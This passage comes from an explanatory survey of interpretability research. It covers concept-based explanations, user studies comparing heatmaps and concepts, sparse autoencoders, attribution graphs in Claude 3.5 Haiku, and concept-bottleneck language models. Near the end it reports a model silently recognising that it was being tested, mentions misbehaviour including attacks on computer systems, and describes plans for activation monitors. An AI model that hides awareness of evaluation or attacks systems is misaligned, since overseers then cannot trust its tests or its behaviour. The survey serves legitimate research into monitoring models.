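To check the measures themselves, they borrowed the idea of randomisation. The network was a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the objects in Caltech-101, a standard set of photographs. They scored a perfect explanation, made from the final layer's own weights, then gave it random importance scores, and finally made the concept directions random too. A good measure should report no error at first and large errors afterwards. These are the errors in the probabilities:

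| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importance | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ICE's | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ConceptSHAP's measure gave the meaningless explanation a much better score than the perfect one. ICE's measure did not detect the random importance scores. SURF passed, but its zero in the first column was guaranteed because the perfect explanation has exactly the form that SURF assumes.

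Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven methods that find concepts automatically, using five concepts per class. CDISCO uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to represent activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. The last row of the table repeats the random explanation for comparison.

| Method | Error in class scores | Error in probabilities | Same top class as the model |
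|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Random explanation | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

The bottom four methods predicted the class scores no better than the random explanation. Results on other tasks were also poor. When the model estimated people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's predictions differed from the model's by an average of 3.67 years and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as concepts were added. HU-MCD was ahead of MCD only when both had few concepts, so the advantage it had shown in deletion tests held only partly here.

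Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most methods did badly because they learn a class's concepts only from pictures of that class. The concepts for "zebra" may describe zebras well but give a meaningless zebra score to a picture of a teapot. SURF counts that score as an error because it tests every class on every picture. ICE's 98.9% agreement on the top class may be more relevant to someone who wants to know only why the network called a picture a zebra. The importance scores also differ in purpose. CRAFT's Sobol indices are meant for ranking concepts and have no sign, so they make poor weights in a sum.

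The results are still a serious warning, because they come from the final layer, where an exact explanation in terms of directions exists. SURF can't yet test earlier layers, and it doesn't measure whether people can understand the concepts.

### Reliability differs between concepts

A single score for a whole method can hide differences between its concepts. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) tested three concepts separately in 40 photographs of the retina: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The concepts came from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, an image-and-text model that answered a fixed question about each concept.

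The test works like LIME but uses a concept's score instead of the class score. The program cuts each photograph into about seven patches, makes 50 copies with some patches blacked out, and records how each concept's score changes. Faithfulness is the correlation between how strongly the blackout affected the concept's region and how much the score changed. The table shows its range over four datasets.

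| Concept | MedSAM | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.41 to 0.62 | 0.18 to 0.45 |
| Blood vessels | 0.13 to 0.50 | 0.58 to 0.71 |
| Optic disc | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.17 to 0.38 |

Qwen2.5-VL's answers about blood vessels followed the evidence in all four datasets, but its answers about lesions had no statistically significant relationship with the evidence in any of them. Checking the model's answers about blood vessels would therefore give a doctor no grounds for trusting its answers about lesions.

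Another test added a date to the photographs and measured how much of each explanation stayed the same, from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-VL's lesion explanations scored at least 0.98, even though they were among the least faithful. This can happen because an explanation that barely responds to the image will also barely change when a date is added.

These figures are rough because they come from ten photographs per dataset, and black patches can introduce artefacts. The test also covers only the link between the picture and the concept. The experiment included no diagnosis, so it couldn't show whether a diagnosis would depend on the lesions. Mollapour and colleagues note that a high faithfulness score doesn't prove that a concept caused an output.

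### When a heatmap and a concept score agree

When a heatmap and a concept score agree, how much that confirms the explanation depends on how the two were computed. A gradient heatmap and a TCAV score both use the gradient of the later layers, so if that gradient is misleading, both will be wrong.

Suppose the toy model's output can't exceed 2. Image A, which would otherwise score 2.5, now scores 2, and small changes to the image no longer affect the output. Every pixel's gradient is zero, and so is the stripe sensitivity. Removing the stripe by making the first two pixels alike still lowers the output from 2 to 0.5, so the stripe matters even though the heatmap and the concept score both indicate that it doesn't.

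Replacing one of the gradients with a deletion test doesn't always make the evidence independent. In the penultimate layer, deleting a concept gives it the same score as gradient times input. Both calculations also use the same concept directions, so if the stripe vector partly represents grass, both scores will be distorted.

Agreement between two methods is much stronger evidence when one of them changes the input itself. With the horse pictures, heatmaps suggested that the classifier used the copyright tag, and pasting the tag onto a car confirmed it without using gradients or relevance scores. Edited restaurant reviews can check a concept score in the same way. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods, including all those based on gradients, measure associations, and become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. An edit can also mislead, by changing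 more than one concept, but it is unlikely to go wrong in the same way as a gradient.

Disagreement between two explanations can be useful even before anyone edits a picture. For the model that responds only to grass, the entangled stripe vector gave a TCAV score of 1 for stripes, but gradient times input for image A is (0, 0, 0.5), which attributes the output to grass alone. An analyst who compared the two would have a reason to check the pictures used to compute the stripe vector.

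## Do concepts help people understand a model better than heatmaps do?

An explanation can describe the model accurately and still mislead the reader. People who saw only the heatmap of image A, (2, 0, 0.5), might expect image C to score at least as high because it has the same white first pixel, but A scores 2.5 and C only 0.5. The concept list for A (stripe 2, grass 0.5) would give them a better chance of predicting C's lower score, provided they noticed that C has no stripe. To find out whether concepts help in practice, researchers have to show people explanations and see what they conclude.

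### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, so that each picture contained two competing cues, the image and the caption. They trained four networks, each with a different share of random captions. In the cleanest set, the caption was always right, so every picture of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. In the other sets, they replaced some or all of the captions with random words such as "rabbit".

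They then tested each network on pictures without captions, so a network that had relied on the caption would lose accuracy. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, the networks trained with less reliable captions did better on this test. The TCAV score for the picture followed the same pattern. It was high for cabs in every network, and for cucumbers it rose as the captions became less reliable.

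Accuracy on pictures without captions is only an approximate ground truth for whether the network relies on captions. A network that had learned to answer from either cue alone would do well on these pictures even if captions still influenced its answers. Testing it on pictures with deliberately wrong captions would have revealed this.

Kim and colleagues next asked 50 online workers to judge the same thing from heatmaps, made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Each worker saw heatmaps from either the network whose captions were always right or the one whose captions were all random. In each of six tasks, they looked at four pictures with their heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.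 For cabs, workers who saw the first network's heatmaps thought the caption mattered more, while those who saw the second's noticed no difference.

The experiment shows that these heatmaps were hard to read, but it doesn't show that people understand TCAV better. Kim and colleagues compared workers' readings of heatmaps with computed TCAV scores, which the workers never saw. A fairer test would have shown TCAV scores to a second group of workers, or had a computer read the heatmaps too, for example by comparing their values inside and outside the caption. The task also suited TCAV because the researchers already knew which two concepts to compare.

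### Predicting the model's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, proposed a more demanding test. Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its answers to new inputs. Participants first study some images along with the model's answer and an explanation for each. They then predict the model's answers for new images without any explanations, since an explanation might give the answer away. The score compares them with people who studied the same images and answers without explanations:

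utility = (share of the model's answers predicted after training with explanations) / (share predicted after training without them)

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online. After screening, about 240 remained for each of three tasks, or about 30 for each of eight conditions. Six conditions used different heatmap methods, one used no explanation, and a control group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the image without using the model. Each person completed three rounds, each with five training images and seven test images, and the final score combines the rounds. A utility of 1 means that the explanations didn't help.

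The tasks were:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The network relied on the background, such as snow. It was wrong about half of the images, so people who relied on their own knowledge of dogs would predict its answers poorly.
- **Leaves.** The network distinguished two plant families whose leaves laypeople can't tell apart by shape.
- **Foxes.** The network often confused red foxes with kit foxes, and half of the images were ones it had got wrong.

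Fel and colleagues later ran the same test on two methods that find concepts automatically, ACE and CRAFT. One group saw only CRAFT's concepts, each illustrated by example crops, and another also saw heatmaps showing where each concept appeared.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
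| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and their heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

Heatmaps helped on the first two tasks. For huskies and wolves, people without explanations predicted 61.6% of the network's answers, and people trained with Grad-CAM predicted 82.5%. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also gave statistically significant improvements. For leaves, only the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave significant improvements. No heatmap helped with the foxes.

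To explain this result, Colin and colleagues suspected that heatmaps show which parts of an image matter to the model but not what about those parts matters. A heatmap may mark a fox's ears without showing whether their shape, width or colour is important. Across all methods and tasks, heatmaps were less useful when the regions they marked looked similar in both classes, as they did for the foxes. With only three tasks, however, this pattern could reflect some other difference between the fox task and the other two. Faithfulness, as measured by the deletion test, didn't explain the result, since some of the heatmaps that did best on that test were the least useful to people.

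Concepts did worse than every heatmap with the foxes, where they should have helped most if this explanation is right, because they are supposed to supply the missing "what". People trained with CRAFT's concepts and heatmaps predicted 52% of the answers and those trained with ACE predicted 47%, compared with 60% for people without explanations. Concepts may have done worse because both methods illustrate them with fragments of pictures, and fragments of the two foxes look much alike.

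CRAFT's clearest success was with the huskies and wolves, where people who saw both concepts and heatmaps correctly predicted 94.5% of the model's answers. Those who saw only concepts predicted 84.8%, barely more than the Grad-CAM group, so the advantage came from combining the two. For leaves, CRAFT beat the plain gradient by about one percentage point. Fel and colleagues also reused the heatmap results from the earlier experiment rather than randomly assigning people to see concepts or heatmaps.

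### Spotting a planted cue

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether people could tell from an explanation that a network relied on an accidental cue. They trained two networks, only one of which used a thick black border around the picture. For each explanation method, 25 online workers saw explanations for pictures with the border and judged whether the border had affected the prediction.

| Explanation | Correctly said the border mattered | Correctly said it did not |
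|---|---|---|
| Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People were significantly more accurate overall with CRP than with each of the four heatmap methods in the study, which also included SHAP and ordinary layer-wise relevance propagation. With CRP, they still concluded that the border mattered in more than a quarter of the cases where it had no effect.

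Participants' impressions did not match how well they did. The integrated gradients group did little better than guessing but reported the highest confidence, about 77%, compared with 76% for CRP. Participants also rated CRP as the least clear of the five methods, perhaps because it gave them more to look at.

The workers knew which cue to look for, and Achtibat and colleagues warn that this may have affected the results. This knowledge probably matters a good deal, since TCAV helped only people who had been warned about such cues in Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed study.

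Concepts did worse in a study where participants had to work out for themselves which of several features mattered. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) generated pictures of two imaginary block animals, Peeky and Stretchy, that differed mainly in the position of their legs. They also made colour and block shape partly predictive of the animal. They then changed one feature at a time to measure its effect on the network. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of the predictions, colour 7.1%, block shape 3.9% and the irrelevant background 2.6%.

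The 240 participants rated each feature as relevant or irrelevant to the network's predictions. One group saw concepts that an algorithm had found, each illustrated by five pictures with highlighted regions. A second group saw no explanation, only a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, ordered from those the network classified most confidently as Peekies to those it classified most confidently as Stretchies. The grid group did better than the concept group. A third group saw counterfactuals, in which each picture gradually changed until the network's prediction changed, and did about as well as the grid group.

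The concepts may have been poor examples of their kind. They came from a layer about halfway through the network, and even the five that Sixt and colleagues selected correlated only weakly with the output (0.21 to 0.34). Highlighted regions are also a clumsy way to show the position of the legs relative to the body. The result still sets a useful minimum standard, since anyone can make a grid of pictures sorted by a model's output. Neither the caption experiment nor the border experiment compared its explanations with such a grid.

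### Recognising a concept

Many user studies of concepts test whether people can recognise a concept, which is easier than understanding the model. Fel and colleagues asked 36 machine learning experts and 37 laypeople to find the odd one out among five image crops, four of which showed the same CRAFT concept. The experts succeeded 70% of the time and the laypeople 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. When CRAFT split a concept into narrower ones, accuracy rose to 75% and 67%, although only the laypeople's improvement was statistically significant. The concepts were coherent, but a person can recognise grass in a set of crops without knowing whether the network uses it to identify a wolf.

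Several newer studies have the same limitation, because none of their tasks required participants to predict what the model would do. Elisha and colleagues had 58 people match a highlighted concept to one of five candidates and describe the concepts in one or two words. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) describes a survey in which 32 people judged whether a highlighted region was a valid part of a named object. In *FaCT* (2025), 38 people rated how interpretable concepts were, with or without a heatmap on the example pictures.

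*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) showed the same 24 people heatmaps, concepts and example-based explanations. But the explanations were mock-ups, which let the researchers control exactly what people saw. Mock-ups can reveal which format people find easier to use, but not how well each method conveys a real model's behaviour.

### What happens when doctors use them

In medicine, the usual test is whether explanations improve a doctor's decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Heatmaps and other attributions appeared in 37 of the studies, and concepts in only six. The median study had ten clinicians, and only eight studies had a low risk of bias.

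Clinicians often liked heatmaps, but the better studies found little effect on their decisions. In one, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own and 87.7% with a model's prediction. Adding SmoothGrad heatmaps raised accuracy to 88.5%, not a significant improvement, and 31% of the changes surgeons made after seeing the heatmaps were wrong. In another study, 45 emergency physicians saw predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while treating real patients, and did not change their diagnoses. A breast cancer study with 28 clinicians found that more detailed explanations, including maps of the tumour's location, made diagnoses less accurate.

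The results for concepts are more favourable but come from much weaker evidence. In a study of pregnancy ultrasound at six hospitals, 46 clinicians found concept explanations useful in about three quarters of cases. This was their opinion, not a measure of accuracy. Five gastroenterologists preferred concepts to gradient heatmaps.

Three small studies of prostate scans come closest to a direct comparison. In two of them, with ten radiologists each, heatmaps and similar attributions did not help. Radiologists in one study distrusted the attributions because they marked the wrong places, and those in the other did not detect lesions any better. In the third study, interactive concept explanations improved seven radiologists' understanding and made their scores on a standard scale for suspicious lesions more accurate. Ud Din and colleagues take this as evidence that the type of explanation matters,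 but the studies also differed in design, and the interactivity may have helped as much as the concepts did.

An explanation can also make a wrong prediction more convincing. In a study of six clinicians, explanations based on concepts and typical examples increased the clinicians' confidence in the model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment with 92 radiologists, which they left out of their main analysis because people had designed the explanations by hand. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical descriptions of the lesion made the radiologists less likely to follow incorrect advice. Doctors' diagnoses can improve simply because they trust an accurate model more, so better diagnoses don't prove that doctors understand the model.

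### Language models as simulated users

User studies are expensive, which limits how many methods researchers can compare. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the people in the prediction test with language models. The language model receives a description of the task and a list of the concepts that matter for each class, and may also see some example texts with the classifier's answers. It then predicts the classifier's answers to new texts. The main experiment covered 24,560 combinations of settings with GPT-4o-mini and cost about seven dollars.

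Poché and colleagues compared five ways of finding concepts in classifiers that sorted short biographies by occupation, film reviews by sentiment and tweets by emotion. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which CRAFT also uses, ranked first, followed by sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis. Two other standard factorisations ranked below giving no explanation. The rankings from two Gemini models were broadly similar and also had non-negative matrix factorisation first.

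The margins were modest. Non-negative factorisation won 65% of its comparisons against having no explanation, counting ties as half a win, but only 53% against a simple baseline that treated each of the layer's units as a concept. Methods that preserved more of the classifier's behaviour tended to rank higher, whereas in Colin and colleagues' study, greater faithfulness did not make heatmaps more useful.

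Explanations clearly improved GPT-4o-mini's predictions only when Poché and colleagues hid the class names, for example by replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0". With the real names, GPT-4o-mini could apparently classify the biography without using the concepts. People can take the same shortcut, which is why Colin and colleagues chose so many images that their networks got wrong.

Using language models in place of people can show whether an explanation contains information that helps predict the classifier's outputs, so it is a cheap way to decide which methods to test on people. It can't show whether people would notice that information or have the patience to use it. Poché and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' results correlated with people's, but acknowledge that there is no proof that people would rank these methods in the same order. ConSim also compares concept methods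 only with each other, not with heatmaps.

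## How are concepts and attribution combined in large language models?

The classifiers in the ConSim study gave each text one label, so a short list of concepts could account for the whole output. A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so there is no single output to explain. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and an attribution explains only one of those logits. For a 200-token prompt and a 300-token answer, scoring the effect of every earlier token on each answer token takes 104,850 scores, many of them for commas and word endings.

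Adding these up gives each word of the prompt a single score but hides how words work together. Baniecki and colleagues show this with a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that adds whole numbers. When a minus sign comes before the token "-5", most of the token's score comes from its combination with the minus sign, and the token has little effect alone.

A model may also rely on an intermediate step that doesn't appear in the prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A heatmap of the prompt can mark "capital" and "Dallas" but not "Texas", because that word isn't there. The model may have first identified the state as Texas, or it may have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. To tell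 which, researchers have to look for the concept of Texas in the activations.

### Rewriting activations as features

A concept activation vector would require the analyst to think of Texas first. Single units of the network need no such guess, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to separate the concepts again. It works in five steps:

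1. **Record.** Run the language model on a large body of text and save one layer's activations, h, at every token.
2. **Encode.** Compute a list of feature amounts, a = max(0, Wh + b), that is much longer than h.
3. **Rebuild.** Add up the features' directions, each of length 1, in those amounts: ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …
4. **Train.** Adjust W, b and the directions to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ. The first term penalises lost information. The second penalises large amounts, so most features end up at zero for any given token.
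5. **Label.** Read the passages in which a feature is most active and name what they have in common.

The sum in step 3 has the same form as CRAFT's factorisation of image activations, but the list of directions, called a dictionary, is far longer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a related kind of dictionary with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. An average of 235 features were active per token.

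As in Network Dissection, the label shows when a feature is active but not whether the later layers use it.

### Activation times gradient

To estimate how much a feature contributed to a logit ℓ, researchers multiply its amount by the derivative:

effect of feature i ≈ aᵢ · ∂ℓ/∂aᵢ = aᵢ · (dᵢ · ∇ℓ(h))

This is gradient times input, with features in place of pixels. The bracketed term on the right is TCAV's concept sensitivity, but for a direction that nobody had to define in advance.

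Suppose that the logit for "Austin" depends on four features in this way:

ℓ = 0.5 × Dallas + 2 × max(0, Texas + capital − 4) − California

The first term is a memorised shortcut, and the second is a two-step route that needs enough of "Texas" and "capital" together. With the amounts in the table, the logit is 1 + 2 − 0 = 3.

| Feature | Amount | Gradient | Amount × gradient | Drop when switched off |
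|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Texas | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| capital | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| California | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column checks the estimates by showing how much the logit changes when the researcher subtracts aᵢdᵢ from the activations and runs the rest of the model. The estimate for "Dallas" is exact. The estimate for "Texas" is three times too large, because the second term reaches zero once the amount of "Texas" has fallen by 1, and removing the rest changes nothing. "California" has a gradient of −1 but no effect, because the prompt contained none of it.

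One backward pass gives the gradients for all the features, while switching off each feature requires another run of the model. It therefore makes sense to use gradients to pick out a few promising features and then switch those off.

### Tracing effects from feature to feature

The estimates above measure only a feature's effect on the output, so they don't show whether the "Dallas" feature activated the "Texas" feature. Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced at Anthropic, also estimate the effects of features on each other.

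In a transformer, attention layers move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate what the MLPs compute. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to all the later ones. They then replace the MLPs with these features to get a "replacement model". On a test that left out the easiest tokens, the best replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the original model's next token half of the time.

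That isn't close enough to explain a particular answer, so they adjust the replacement for each prompt. They add whatever the features failed to reproduce as a fixed correction, and they freeze the attention layers' choices of which tokens to draw on. The outputs now match the original's exactly. Between one feature and the next, everything is also linear, so the strength of a link is

link from s to t = aₛ × ∂(input to t)/∂aₛ

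and the links into a feature add up to its total input. This is activation times gradient again, but here it divides up each feature's input exactly. The only bends left are the thresholds at which features switch on.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A program removes the weak ones, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. People then group similar features by hand.

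In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. These combine with "capital" features to activate features that promote the word "Austin". A direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" operates alongside this two-step route.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this on the original model. They set groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal value, a stronger intervention than switching them off. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the features that promote naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

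Part of the agreement between the graph and the test is automatic. The technique holds features fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the change to "Sacramento".

An addition problem shows how easily a reader can overinterpret an attribution graph. For 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had kept the approximate size and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have made the model add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

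The analysis of a rhyming couplet comes closest to explaining a longer answer. The couplet's first line ends in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature there made the model write a different line ending in "habit". Scoring the words of the prompt could not have revealed this, because neither word had appeared yet. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

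The researchers report that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

### Poor labels and missing pieces

Labels are often rough. Ameisen and colleagues found that people's labels were generally more reliable than those a language model wrote, but people also simplify, and a reader who sees only a group's label can't tell what each feature in it responds to. In the graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan, the group of features labelled with his name includes one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". In the Dallas graph, one of the "Texas" features is specific to law and government in Texas, which has little to do with the question.

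The dictionary is also incomplete, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph shows the missing part as error nodes, which have no labels or incoming links, so a route traced back to one ends there. Because the method freezes attention, a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why.

The replacement model's predictions also get worse across more layers. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. For pairs of features, the graph's predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. The graph is therefore accurate enough to help choose which experiments to run, but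 not to replace them.

The same model can also yield more than one dictionary. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders with different random starting points learned different features, and random versions did as well as trained ones on some standard tests.

If a feature represents a concept, adding its direction to the activations should steer the model's text towards that concept. *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark, found that even simple methods did this better than sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute this result. On the same benchmark, they got autoencoder features to perform almost as well as LoRA, a standard way of retraining a model through a small set of added weights. Their method uses supervision to select and label the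 features, so much of the earlier failure may have come from choosing the wrong features or mislabelling them. But autoencoders were appealing because they find concepts without supervision, and this method gives up some of that advantage.

Other researchers doubt that a dictionary is necessary. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses the model's own MLP neurons, with no extra training. These neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) finds that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active.

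Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from the image classifier InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), whose last layer seemed to be full of neurons that responded to arbitrary mixtures of concepts. With ordinary improvements to the architecture and the same training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata offers this argument as a working hypothesis. If it is right, using a learned dictionary may itself have introduced errors.

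### Building the concepts in

Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, blame the order of events. Researchers train a model only to predict, then look for concepts in it, although nothing in the training made those concepts part of the calculation. They call an attribution faithful, for a given set of interventions, if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement.** The scores predict the effect of each intervention to within a stated tolerance: |actual change in the logit − predicted change| ≤ ξ.
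- **Validity.** Training prepared the model for those interventions.

In the earlier example, the estimated drop for "Texas" is 6 and the actual drop is 2, so the estimate fails the first condition unless ξ is at least 4. A grey square on a photograph fails the second condition if the classifier's training data included no such squares.

Their own model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. Just before its final layer, a concept module splits the activations into three parts:

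h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

Each known concept has a name, a direction and an amount between 0 and 1. The final layer is linear, so every logit splits in the same way. If the amount of a concept is 0.8 and its full direction would add 2.5 to a logit, the concept contributes 2. Setting the amount to 0, with the other parts held fixed, lowers the logit by exactly 2, so ξ is zero.

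The sum would be exact even if the concepts were useless, because the remainder is defined as everything the concepts don't capture. Madsen and colleagues therefore discard random parts of the remainder during training so that the model learns not to depend on it. They also train the known concepts to match labels on the training text.

In Steerling-8B, attribution to the words of the prompt relies on how the model was trained. It learned to fill in masked tokens, rather than to predict the next token as most language models do, so a prompt with a masked word is an ordinary input for it. This removes the main objection to occlusion, at least for words.

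The labels come from Atlas, an automatic system that tagged 1.5 trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts. To test the concept names, Madsen and colleagues showed people the words most characteristic of a concept and asked them to rate how well various names fitted, on a scale from 1 to 5. Atlas's names scored 3.98, names written by other people scored 3.50, and the closest wrong names scored 2.72. This was a pilot study, and it did not test whether the model's directions fit the names.

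On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In test models spanning a thousandfold range of computation, the concept module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. The interpretability measures improved with scale, including how accurately a model predicted concepts and how much of its output passed through them.

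These results weaken the assumption that an interpretable model must perform poorly, but the guarantee covers only the last step, from concepts to output. Madsen and colleagues note that a concept named "sports" might also carry information about gender, in which case its name would be misleading even though its score was correct. The model also has far more unknown concepts than known ones, and the layers below the concept module are as opaque as in any other transformer. For the Dallas prompt, the module could show how much a "Texas" concept added to "Austin", but not how "Dallas" led to "Texas", a step that attribution graphs are meant to trace.

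### Turning activations into text

A newer approach replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

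Anthropic used these descriptions to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, they showed that the model had detected that it was being tested but did not mention this in its answer. Such information is easier to express in a sentence than in a list of features.

However, the training rewards a description only for helping the second model rebuild the activation, not directly for being faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their cases with independent methods. A description also has no score, so finding out what affected the answer still requires a gradient or an intervention.

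The Jacobian lens, another tool for reading activations, already uses gradients. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives of many outputs with respect to many inputs. The lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one linear map per layer, which reads out the concepts that the layer represents. Some positions have very noisy gradients that spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present preliminary work on an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts the activations into clusters, computes a separate table for each, and largely discards the clusters that give poor readouts. It also uses layer-wise relevance propagation for the backward passes. In their tests, this version found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did.

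In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining networks by taking them apart. The team wanted research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the urgency was that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the output may miss more. Lindsey wants better monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Anthropic also has to investigate more cases of misbehaviour, including attacks on real computer systems, and the outcome of an investigation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The written descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations had already revealed one kind of unspoken thought.

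Google DeepMind's team had made a similar turn a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The field hasn't given up on the older aim, though. Cammarata thinks the prospects for understanding networks from their neurons may be far better than most researchers feared.
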